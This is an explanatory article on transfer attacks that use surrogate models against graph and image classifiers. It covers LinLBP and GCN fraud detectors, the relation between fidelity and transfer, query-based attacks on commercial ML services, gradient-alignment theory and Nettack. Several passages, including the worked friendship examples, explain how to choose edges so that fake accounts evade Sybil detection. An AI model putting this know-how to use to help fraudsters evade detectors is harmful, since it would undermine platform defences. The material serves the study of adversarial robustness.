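# Attacking an unseen graph classifier through a surrogate model: how well the surrogate predicts the victim

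## Collective classifiers, surrogates and what it means for one to predict the other

A transfer attack tries to fool a machine-learning model whose internals the attacker cannot see. The attacker builds a stand-in, called a surrogate (or substitute), and works out which changes to the input make it go wrong. The attacker then makes the same changes to the input of the real model, called the victim. The attack succeeds if the victim goes wrong too, which isn't guaranteed because the attacker optimised the changes against the surrogate rather than the victim.

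The victims are classifiers that label the members of a network, such as accounts on a social platform, reviewers on a shopping site or files on a fleet of computers. Companies have used them for years to catch fraud and malware. Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, found large numbers of fake accounts with one called SybilRank, according to *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018). People who run fake accounts have a motive to beat such a detector, and they have an advantage because they control part of the network it analyzes.

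### Labels that spread along friendships

Suppose moderators on a social network have checked a few hundred accounts and marked each one as fraudulent ("positive") or normal ("negative"), leaving many thousands unchecked. An ordinary classifier would label each unchecked account separately, using its profile and posting habits. A collective classifier also uses the friendships between accounts, since an account whose friends are mostly fraudulent is probably fraudulent itself. But most of those friends are unchecked too, and their predicted labels depend on the labels of their own friends, so the classifier has to label all the unchecked accounts jointly.

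Fan and Huang (2017), in *Recurrent Collective Classification*, describe the standard way of doing this, the iterative classification algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guessed label for every account. It then computes what share of each account's neighbours carries each label, feeds those shares and the account's own features to an ordinary classifier, and replaces the old guesses with the classifier's output. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing or it reaches a cutoff. This repetition lets information from the checked accounts reach accounts several friendships away, but mistakes can spread the same way. Fan and Huang point out that a classifier trained as if its neighbours' labels were always right becomes overconfident, and its errors cascade.

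Neighbours are usually informative because of homophily, the tendency of linked people to be alike. Defenders like to use it because a fraudster can rewrite a profile at will but can't befriend a normal user unless that user accepts. Homophily doesn't hold everywhere, though. Wang and colleagues contrast Tuenti with RenRen, a social network where fake and real accounts shared too many friendships for structure-based detection to work well.

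Linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP) reduces the idea to addition. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, who attacked it using guessed parameters, labels and parts of the graph, write the rule in a form that simplifies, when every edge has the same weight, to

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q} + w\mathbf{A}\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ holds a prior score for each account: $+\theta$ if the moderators marked it fraudulent, $-\theta$ if they marked it normal, and 0 if nobody checked it. $\mathbf{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two accounts are friends and a 0 elsewhere. The number $w$ is the weight of a friendship, and $\mathbf{p}$ holds the final scores. An account's final score is its prior score plus $w$ times the sum of its friends' final scores. Since $\mathbf{p}$ appears on both sides of the equation, the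 computer starts from $\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q}$ and applies the rule repeatedly until the scores settle. An account with a negative final score is classified as normal. Wang and Gong set $\theta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.01$ by default.

The older method, loopy belief propagation, multiplies probabilities where LinLBP adds scores. It has to store messages for every edge, and on graphs with loops it can oscillate forever. Wang and colleagues get from products to sums by using the approximation $\ln(1+x) \approx x$ for small $x$. Their analysis also says when the sums are sure to settle: it is enough that $w$ is smaller than one divided by the largest number of friends anyone has. (In their experiments the average number of friends served just as well as the largest.)

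Graph neural networks learn how to combine the neighbours instead of fixing it in advance. The best known is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node, and the first table, $H^{(0)}$, holds the nodes' own features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees (a node's degree is its number of links). $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each layer computes a weighted sum of a node's own row and its neighbours' rows, then applies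 $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$ to the result. In the sum for node $u$, neighbour $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}$. Kipf and Welling mostly use two layers, followed by a function that converts the output to class probabilities. The network can be trained with few labels. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, they used 20 labelled papers per subject.

Wang and Gong use "collective classification" only for methods that pass scores between nodes, and treat graph neural networks as a separate family. In the wider sense, both families are collective classifiers because a node's label depends on its neighbours. But they treat those neighbours differently. In LinLBP, a neighbour with two connections has as much influence as one with two thousand, while in a GCN the one with two thousand has less.

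### The attack in four steps

Attacks on these classifiers differ in their mathematics but mostly follow one sequence.

1. The attacker gathers data: as much of the graph as a web crawler can reach, node features if there are any, and some labels. A fraudster knows at least which accounts are his own.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the data. For a GCN this means fitting weights. For LinLBP it means little more than choosing $\theta$, $w$ and a set of labelled accounts.
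3. The attacker searches for the changes that make the surrogate mislabel the target nodes, within a budget of so many added or deleted edges. This step has full access to everything, because the surrogate belongs to the attacker.
4. The attacker makes those changes in the real network, by sending and dropping friend requests, and the victim labels the altered graph.

The attacker often has to choose the surrogate in step 2 without knowing what the victim model is. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-tests seven attacks under this condition by giving each attack one fixed surrogate, regardless of the victim model.

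Papers differ widely in how much the attacker knows in step 1, and the names for these levels of knowledge are unreliable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, its training input and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the training labels and can train a surrogate on them. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but may see the graph and the node features and may query the victim for its outputs. The paper states explicitly that surrogate attacks which need the training labels are not black-box attacks.

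Other authors do call these attacks black-box. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey of deep learning in general, divide black-box attackers into three kinds. The "non-adaptive" attacker can draw on the victim's training data distribution and fits a local model to it, which comes close to what Jin and colleagues call gray-box. The "adaptive" attacker sends the victim chosen inputs and trains on the answers. The "strict" attacker can only collect inputs it did not choose and the victim's outputs for them. The attacker in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) has the graph, the features and the true labels of the nodes, and lacks only the model. This assumption is common in work on graphs and generous to the attacker, so a reader who sees a "black-box" success should check first whether the attacker had the labels.

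Wang and Gong describe an attacker by three things rather than a single term: whether he knows the parameters, whether he knows the training labels, and whether he has the complete graph or only part of it. This is clumsier, but it shows which piece of knowledge an attack needs.

Papers also differ on when the change reaches the victim. In evasion, the victim has finished training and the attacker alters the graph it then labels. In poisoning, the victim trains on the altered graph. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula, where $G$ is the original graph and $\hat{G}$ the altered one:

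$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G')\big)$$

The attacker picks the altered graph that minimises the attack loss, which falls as the victim $f$ does worse on the targets. Here $\theta$ stands for all of the victim's trained parameters. Setting $G' = G$ gives evasion and setting $G' = \hat{G}$ gives poisoning. For LinLBP the two coincide if the attacker doesn't change the labels, because LinLBP has no fitted parameters that a changed graph could affect.

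### Accuracy, fidelity and agreement under attack

There are three different things one might mean by a good surrogate.

Accuracy is the share of nodes that the surrogate labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and victim give the same label, right or wrong. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction between matching the true label and matching the victim's. Two models that are each right on 90% of accounts may agree on as few as 80% if they make their mistakes on different accounts. A perfect copy of a mediocre victim is also mediocre, because it reproduces every error.

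The attacker needs a third thing, agreement between the surrogate and the victim on the *attacked* graph. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity over a chosen distribution of inputs, and notes that someone building adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) would care about a perturbed distribution and not the natural one. Step 3 ends with a graph on which the surrogate mislabels the target, so with two classes the victim agrees with the surrogate about that target if and only if the attack has transferred.

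Jagielski and colleagues expect attacks to transfer better when the surrogate has higher fidelity, which is plausible as a tendency. But rather than drawing a graph at random, the attacker searches a huge number of possible graphs for one on which the surrogate fails, and this search can easily find a quirk that the victim doesn't share. A surrogate could match the victim on 99 inputs in 100 and still predict the victim wrongly on the graph that the search selects.

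Experiments on image classifiers show that one surrogate can agree with the victim more closely than another, yet produce adversarial examples that transfer less often. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, copied a classifier of traffic signs by sending it about 110,000 queries and training on its answers. One copy learned from images with randomly shifted colours. It scored 62.5% for agreement with the victim on unseen signs, and 27.5% of the adversarial examples built on it made the victim predict the intended wrong class. Another copy learned from images nudged step by step towards other classes. Its agreement was lower, 47.6%, but 84.8% of its adversarial examples worked. The likely reason is that the second set of queries probed the boundaries between classes, where adversarial examples are found. Two copies of one classifier show that this can happen, but not how often.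 *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports a milder case, in which copies with a different architecture from the victim's had high accuracy and agreement, but only 52% to 60% of their adversarial examples transferred to the victim.

Whether a single attack will transfer is harder to predict than the average success rate of many attacks. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogate image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers their training started from, and measured how often they agreed on which adversarial examples would transfer. Among examples that fooled at least one victim, the surrogates agreed on 27% of the untargeted ones and 14% of the targeted ones.

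Transfer must therefore be measured separately. *DeepSteal* (2021), which presents an attack that steals a model's weights from computer memory, gives separate figures for the surrogate's accuracy, its fidelity and the victim's accuracy under the transferred attack. The usual measure in fraud detection is the false negative rate, the share of the attacker's target accounts that the detector classifies as normal. Victims can then be compared by their transfer ratio, which is the rise in the victim's error divided by the rise in the error of the model used to compute the attack.

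Each rise has to start from that model's own error before the attack. In one of Wang and Gong's experiments on a Facebook graph, the attack raised LinLBP's false negative rate from 0 to 0.78. The same edges left DeepWalk, a method that learns a vector for each node from random walks, at 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.78 suggests that about 70% of the damage carried over. But DeepWalk was already missing 25% of the targets before anybody touched the graph, so the transfer ratio is 0.30 / 0.78, or 0.38. (The ratio can exceed 1, if the victim turns out more fragile than the surrogate.)

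### Two classifiers that agree until the attack

A small example that can be worked by hand shows how a surrogate can match its victim's predictions on the clean graph but fail to predict the attack's effect on the victim.

In this example, the target is an unchecked account whose only friend is a labelled fraudster. The fraudster has a score of +0.5 and two friends, including the target. The surrogate is LinLBP with $w = 0.01$. The victim is identical except that it divides each friend's score by that friend's number of friends before adding the scores. Real detectors in the random-walk family, such as SybilRank, also do this. Wang and colleagues explain that a node in these detectors shares its score among its neighbours, so an account with ten friends passes a tenth of its score to each.

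On the clean graph, one round of the rule gives the target a score of 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.005 on the surrogate and 0.01 × 0.5/2 = +0.0025 on the victim, so both label it fraudulent. The attacker then befriends two accounts that the moderators have marked normal. Each has a score of −0.5 and ten friends, counting the new one.

| Friend of the target | Score | Number of friends | Adds on the surrogate | Adds on the victim |
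|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fraudster | +0.5 | 2 | +0.005 | +0.0025 |
| First normal account | −0.5 | 10 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Second normal account | −0.5 | 10 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Target's new score | | | −0.005 | +0.0015 |

The target evades the surrogate but not the victim. A second round doesn't change this, because it shifts each of the three friends' scores by at most 0.05, which is too little to change either sign.

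The two models could well have had near-perfect fidelity before the attack. If all of an account's labelled friends have the same label, both rules give the same sign in the first round, whatever the numbers of friends. This is true of most accounts in a network with strong homophily. The rules can differ only on an account with friends of both labels, and the attacker creates such accounts.

The attacker could have fooled the victim too with the same number of new friendships. Two normal accounts with three friends each, counting the new one, would have contributed −0.5/3 apiece before the multiplication by 0.01, enough to outweigh the fraudster's +0.25. But the surrogate gives the target −0.005 in either case, so step 3 gives the attacker no reason to prefer these accounts. With ten-friend accounts, the attacker would need six. The GCN's square-root weighting falls between the two rules.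 If its neighbour weights are applied to the same scores without the learned part, the original two friendships just barely tip the target to normal.

### What makes graphs harder than images

Most of what researchers know about transfer comes from images, and some of it doesn't apply to graphs. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, and later Jin and colleagues, name several differences. One is that people can check a photograph for tampering by looking at it, but can't do the same with a large graph. Three others bear directly on surrogates.

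Changes to a graph are discrete. An attacker on images can shift every pixel slightly, and the surrogate's gradient (the slope of its loss) gives the direction for all of them at once. A friendship either exists or doesn't, so on a graph the gradient describes a tiny change that nobody can make. Wang and Gong handle this by letting each possible edit take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and rounding at the end, which is an approximation. The search space is also vast, since 4,039 users make about 8.2 million pairs, each of which the attacker could link or unlink. A safety margin is harder to add, too. Juuti and colleagues note that larger perturbations of an image transfer better, so an attacker who doubts his surrogate can perturb the image a bit more. On a graph the smallest increase is a whole edge, and in the example above the margin required four more friendships.

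One new edge also affects many nodes. When the target befriends a normal account that had nine friends, the victim that divides each account's score among its friends reduces that account's influence on each of the nine from a ninth of its score to a tenth. The LinLBP surrogate has no such side effect, so it doesn't predict this change at all. In a two-layer GCN, a new edge can alter the output for any node within two steps of either end, since the degrees change along with the links. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the "attacker nodes" that the attacker can manipulate, and an attack can work through the attacker nodes without touching the target. A surrogate that gets these indirect effects slightly wrong can then mispredict the victim's output for the target.

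Finally, the victim may change when it is retrained on the attacked graph. Node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph while the model trains. Zügner and colleagues argue that the distinction between evasion and poisoning therefore fits graphs poorly, since altering the test nodes also alters the training data, and that a realistic attack must still work after retraining. A surrogate fitted to the clean graph then imitates the victim as it was before retraining. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) criticises attacks with a static surrogate for this, and describes others that update the surrogate as the changes accumulate.

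In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, an attack computed in advance tends to be more effective when the victim retrains on the altered graph, at least for victims without defences. Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a simplified GCN as its surrogate. Allowed to change only one edge, it made four kinds of graph neural network mislabel 27.8% of target nodes on average when the victims kept their old weights, and 32.5% when they retrained.

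## The first surrogate attacks on commercial classifiers, and the theory of why attacks transfer

An attacker who has no labelled data can send inputs to the victim and record the labels it returns. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction service, which automatically trained classifiers on whatever data a customer uploaded. They uploaded MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each service trained a classifier that was about 92% accurate and whose internals they couldn't see. They then attacked both classifiers using only the label returned for each image.

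### Buying labels with queries

The attack on each service ran in a loop.

1. The attacker takes 100 digit images from outside the victim's training set and has the victim label them.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the labelled images.
3. The attacker makes one new image from every image in the set, has the victim label the new ones, and adds them to the set.
4. The attacker trains a new surrogate on the larger set and goes back to step 3.

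The new images in step 3 come from the surrogate's own gradient:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x f_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

$O(x)$ is the label that the victim gave to image $x$, and $f_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's score for that label. Each pixel moves by $\lambda$, set to 0.1 of the range from black to white, in whichever direction raises the score. The queries therefore probe the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive, where its mistakes would matter most. Papernot and colleagues also tried reversing the direction every three rounds. When the surrogate and victim were both neural networks, this increased the share of test digits on which they agreed from 78% to 89%.

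The set doubles every round of this loop, so three rounds take 800 queries, six take 6,400 and ten take 102,400. A service may well notice or charge for that many. After the third round, Papernot and colleagues therefore extended only 400 randomly chosen images per round, picked by reservoir sampling. The computer puts the first 400 images into a "reservoir" and then goes through the rest in order. For the 401st image it draws a random whole number from 1 to 401, for the 402nd a number from 1 to 402, and so on. If the number is 400 or less, the new image replaces the one in the slot with that number. Every image ends up with the same chance of selection, however long the list is. With this change, six rounds take 2,000 queries and ten take 3,600, but fidelity in the example above fell back to 83%.

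They attacked by shifting every pixel of 10,000 test digits by 0.3 in the direction that raised the surrogate's loss. The table gives the percentage of the altered digits that the victims misclassified.

| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19 | 88.94 |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44 | 84.50 |
| Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83 | 97.72 |
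| Neural network, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68 | 91.57 |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43 | 92.05 |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78 | 97.17 |

Both victims misread about 8% of digits before the attack, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors. Retraining didn't help much. When Papernot and colleagues added adversarial images to the Google classifier's training data and attacked it again with a new surrogate, it misclassified 94.2% of the new adversarial images after three rounds.

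These victims were easy to attack, however. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, a simple model that weights each pixel and adds up the results, so the best 800-query surrogate was the same type of model as the victim. In separate tests on digits, adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions trained on different data more than 94% of the time. A neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38% of the examples, depending on the type of model used to create them.

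There is also a hint here that fidelity isn't what made the simple surrogate good. Against a logistic regression that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the plain loop gave a neural-network surrogate 82% fidelity and a logistic one only 72%. Yet the logistic surrogate did more damage to Amazon's classifier at 800 queries. (The comparison is loose, because the fidelity figures come from a longer run against a different victim.)

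Commercial image recognition services were harder targets. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services from Amazon, Google, Baidu and Alibaba with 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack method. They trained their surrogates on public images without querying the victims, which the companies had trained on private data. Every kind of transfer attack they tried worked some of the time, but on average the attacks performed poorly.

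### Stepping uphill on somebody else's slope

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) explain why an attack on one model can work on another when the attacker trains a surrogate on similar data and sends the victim no queries.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length $\lVert g\rVert$ is the rate of that rise. If the input changes by a small step $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot g$. The attacker doesn't know $g$, only the surrogate's gradient $\hat{g}$, and so takes a step of length $e$ along that:

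$$\delta = e\,\frac{\hat{g}}{\lVert\hat{g}\rVert}$$

The victim's loss then rises by

$$\Delta\ell \approx \delta\cdot g = e\,\frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\lVert\hat{g}\rVert} = e\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along $g$ itself, for which the cosine is 1, and get $e\lVert g\rVert$. Dividing one by the other leaves the cosine. If the cosine is 0.3, the transferred step has 30% of the white-box effect.

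For example, suppose the step has length 0.1, the victim's gradient has length 2, and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3. The white-box attacker raises the loss by 0.2, and the attacker with the surrogate raises it by 0.06. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out. The attacker with the surrogate could make up the difference with a step 3.3 times as long, if the approximation holds that far. A cosine of 0.3 is also well above chance. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

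That 30% is a share of the rise in loss, not a transfer ratio of 0.3. A label flips only when the loss passes some threshold. If the white-box step barely reaches that threshold, a step with 30% of its effect won't flip the label. With a large budget, both steps may flip it.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues use to explain transfer. The first is the size of the victim's gradient, which depends only on the victim. The attacker can't change it, but a defender can reduce it by regularisation, which penalises large weights during training so that the model's output changes more gently. The second is the alignment of the two gradients, given by the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on both models. An attacker can't measure it without the victim's gradient, but can try to choose a surrogate for which it is likely to be high.

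The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. It matters because real attacks take many steps, climbing towards a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the same kind of surrogate trained on a fresh sample of data would have its peak somewhere else, there is little reason to expect the victim's loss to peak where this surrogate's does. Demontis and colleagues estimate the variability by training the surrogate on ten different samples and computing the variance of the loss at a given input.

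They tested the theory on classifiers that distinguish the digit 8 from the digit 9. They trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. Each of several kinds of classifier had a strongly regularised "low-complexity" version and a weakly regularised "high-complexity" one. When surrogate and victim were better aligned, transferred attacks kept more of the white-box damage. The low-complexity surrogates varied less from sample to sample and, on average, transferred better. This held even when the surrogates had only 20% of their data, about 1,200 images, and the victims' test errors under attack were similar to those with the full set. A small sample was therefore enough for the attack, though it came from the same collection as the victim's data.

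In poisoning, by contrast, where the attacker adds harmful examples to the victim's training data, the best surrogates were usually those whose complexity matched the victim's, and low variability mattered less than alignment. In some cases the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack, probably because a smoother surrogate helped the search find a better local maximum.

### Does the advice hold up on images?

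The advice to use a simple surrogate does not hold in general. Mao and colleagues compared surrogates with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all versions of one neural network, and found that the damage from transferred attacks neither rose nor fell steadily with depth. They present this as contradicting Demontis and colleagues, but that is only partly fair. Mao and colleagues measure complexity by counting layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues are concerned with how much the loss surface varies.

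Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, come closer to explaining why attacks transfer. They studied surrogates that had undergone adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training. Training on slightly altered images produced better surrogates for attacking, while training on strongly altered ones produced worse. They attribute this to a trade-off between two desirable properties. As the alterations grow, the surrogate's loss surface gets steadily smoother, which should help attacks transfer, but its gradient becomes steadily less aligned with the victim's. They suspect that alignment falls because the altered images differ from the victim's training data. Random changes to the training images, such as blending two pictures, also reduced alignment. The surrogates that these changes made most accurate on new images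 were the worst for attacking, so accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a surrogate.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether a more robust surrogate (one that is harder to attack) produces better transfer attacks on defended victims. They ranked 68 defended classifiers of small colour photographs by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate, and ran nine attacks from each. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that robustness isn't a significant factor. With ten surrogates, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The correlation could also be near zero if transfer rises with robustness and then falls,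 as Zhang and colleagues describe.

It clearly did matter whether the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the average rise in the victims' error, in percentage points, over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one in the middle of the robustness ranking.

| Surrogate | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
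| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |

An evaluation that attacks a defended victim only from undefended surrogates will therefore make the defence look much better than it is. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that compares many attacks, similarly warns that good results on standard models don't always carry over to defended ones.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, worry about the opposite error, that common tests overstate transfer. Researchers often let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255 and count any wrong label as a success. Under those rules, the best of seven attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 network fooled three other architectures 71.9% of the time on average. With a limit of 4 steps, the figure was 14.3%, although the attack still fooled the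 surrogate 96.4% of the time. They take this as evidence that large changes can spoil the picture for any model without exploiting a weakness that the models share.

That is possible, but the fall alone doesn't establish it. In the linear formula, the rise in loss is proportional to the step length, so a quarter of the budget should produce a quarter of the effect even if the weakness is entirely shared. And a plain gradient attack with the same limit of 16 fooled the three victims only 6.2% of the time. If changes of that size were enough to spoil a picture for every model, the plain attack should have done better. The 71.9% figure depends on both the surrogate and the budget, so it means little unless the budget is given.

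Their tests also count against the common assumption that attacks transfer because architectures are alike. They took two ResNet-50 networks, one with adversarial training and one without, and ran the seven attacks in both directions with the limit at 4. Attacks computed on the ordinary network fooled the robust one at most 2.2% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. By contrast, robust networks with different architectures were sensitive in similar places, and attacks transferred between them relatively well, given how hard they were to fool at all. The alignment theory would predict this.

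The attacker also can't tell from the surrogate how well an attack is working on the victim. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and re-ran some of them for longer than usual. The success rate on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victims often kept growing for many more steps, in one case from under 20% to nearly 80%. But against a victim with adversarial training, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, even as the loss on the surrogate kept rising. They recommend testing with small budgets, robust victims and specific target labels, because almost every attack succeeds in easier settings.

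That decline suggests that the slope at the starting point isn't a reliable guide to the whole path. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tests this directly by trying to predict which images will have a different transfer-attack outcome when the attacker randomly resizes the image at each step. Gradient alignment at the unaltered image predicted this in none of eight pairs of models. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps predicted it in all eight, though weakly (a correlation of about 0.2). *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) also found no relation between the cosine at the starting point and the damage, but its test was small, and a badly fitted surrogate may have distorted its damage figures.

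Gradient alignment seems to explain why attacks transfer, provided it is measured along the path the attack takes. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the clean input is a first estimate that is quick to compute.

### Edges don't come in small steps

The derivation assumes a small change to the input, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. The query loop has the same problem, because it can't make a new query by changing a friendship by 0.1.

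The budget also works differently on graphs. An image attack uses every pixel, and the cosine compares the two models' gradients over all of them. An attacker who may flip ten edges picks the ten candidates with the most promising gradients and ignores the rest. In a network with 8.2 million pairs of users, the two gradients could differ on nearly all the pairs and still match on those ten, or the reverse, so the cosine over all pairs is a poor guide to whether they match on the ten.

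The theory can still hold when an attacker can only switch features on or off. Demontis and colleagues also attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, where each feature, such as a permission or a suspicious web address, is either present or absent, and the attacker could add at most 30. The paper's main findings held there, including the advantage of low-complexity surrogates. Unlike a new friendship, though, a permission added to one app leaves every other app unchanged.

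A small example shows how the gradient can mislead on a graph. Take a detector that, like SybilRank, divides each account's score among its friends, and give a new friendship a strength $t$ that can run from 0 to 1. A new friend with score $s$ and $d$ existing friends contributes, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{t\,s}{d+t}$$

to the target's score. The slope at $t=0$ is $s/d$, but the complete friendship contributes $s/(d+1)$. Suppose that the attacker wants to push the target's score down and can befriend one of two accounts. The first has a score of −0.3 and one friend, so its slope is −0.30. The second has a score of −0.5 and two friends, for a slope of −0.25. The gradient favours the first account. Once the friendship is made, though, the first contributes −0.15 and the second −0.17, so the second was the better choice.

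The attacker makes this mistake even if the surrogate is a perfect copy of the victim and the cosine is 1. The attacker could avoid it by evaluating each candidate edge as a complete flip, but that would require one calculation per candidate.

Attacking a victim that retrains on the altered graph is closer to the poisoning experiments, where a surrogate whose complexity matched the victim's usually did better than a simple one. But those experiments added new training examples to raise the victim's overall error, while an attacker on a graph rewires links between existing accounts, often to change the label of a single account.

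## A linear surrogate for graph neural networks: Nettack

The gradient of an edge can mislead an attacker. The attacker can instead calculate the effect of changing the whole edge, but this requires a separate calculation for each candidate. Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses a surrogate simple enough that each calculation takes little compute.

The problem they start from has two levels. The attacker wants a target node $v_0$, whose correct class is $c_{old}$, to end up in any other class $c$:

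$$\max_{A',X'}\;\ln\frac{\max_{c\neq c_{old}}P_c(A',X',\theta^*)}{P_{c_{old}}(A',X',\theta^*)}\quad\text{where } \theta^* \text{ minimises } L(\theta;A',X')$$

Here $A'$ and $X'$ are the adjacency matrix and the feature table after the attack, and $P_c$ is the probability that the victim then assigns to class $c$ for the target. The outer level searches for the changes that make some wrong class as likely as possible compared with the correct one. The inner level retrains the victim on the changed graph. The victim's weights $\theta^*$ minimise the training loss $L$ on that graph, so they depend on the changes the attacker is considering.

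Nobody can solve this problem exactly on a real network. In Cora-ML, a citation network of machine-learning papers, the attacker could link a target to more than 2,000 others, and scoring each link exactly would mean training a new GCN. The changes also interact, so the best set of five edges may not include the best single edge. Zügner and colleagues simplify the problem by training the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeping its weights fixed during the search. They also remove the GCN's nonlinearity.

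### Collapsing two layers into one

With two layers, the GCN computes

$$Z=\text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A}XW^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is short for the degree-scaled adjacency matrix $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$. If a function that leaves every number alone takes the place of $\sigma$, nothing separates the matrices any more and the attacker can multiply them together:

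$$Z'=\text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2XW\big),\qquad W=W^{(1)}W^{(2)}$$

The target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ gives the weight of every node's features in the target's scores. Each entry adds up the two-step routes from the target to the corresponding node, where a step may stay in place along a self-link. Routes through nodes with many links count for less, and nodes more than two links away have a weight of zero.

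The softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. That total is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the ratio between two classes' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the surrogate loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(A,X)=\max_{c\neq c_{old}}\big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0,c}-\big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0,c_{old}}$$

This is a margin, the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct one. When it is positive, the surrogate mislabels the target.

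Nettack raises the margin one change at a time:

1. List every edge and every feature that the attacker is allowed to flip.
2. Compute what the margin would be after each flip.
3. Make the flip that gives the highest margin.
4. Go back to step 1 until the budget is used up.

The victim then trains on the resulting graph. Step 2 is fast because flipping an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ has to be recomputed. The flip changes the degrees of just two nodes, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of the row from its old value in a fixed number of operations. Feature flips are even easier to evaluate because the scores are linear in $X$, so the gradient gives a flip's exact effect on the margin against a given wrong class.

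### One greedy step on five papers

Suppose five papers form a chain, T–A–B–C–D, where each dash is a citation and T is the target. T, A and B are about neural networks, and C and D are about theory. Each neural-network paper's own words contribute −1 to the margin, and each theory paper's own words contribute +1. T's margin is the sum of these numbers, weighted by T's row of $\hat{A}^2$.

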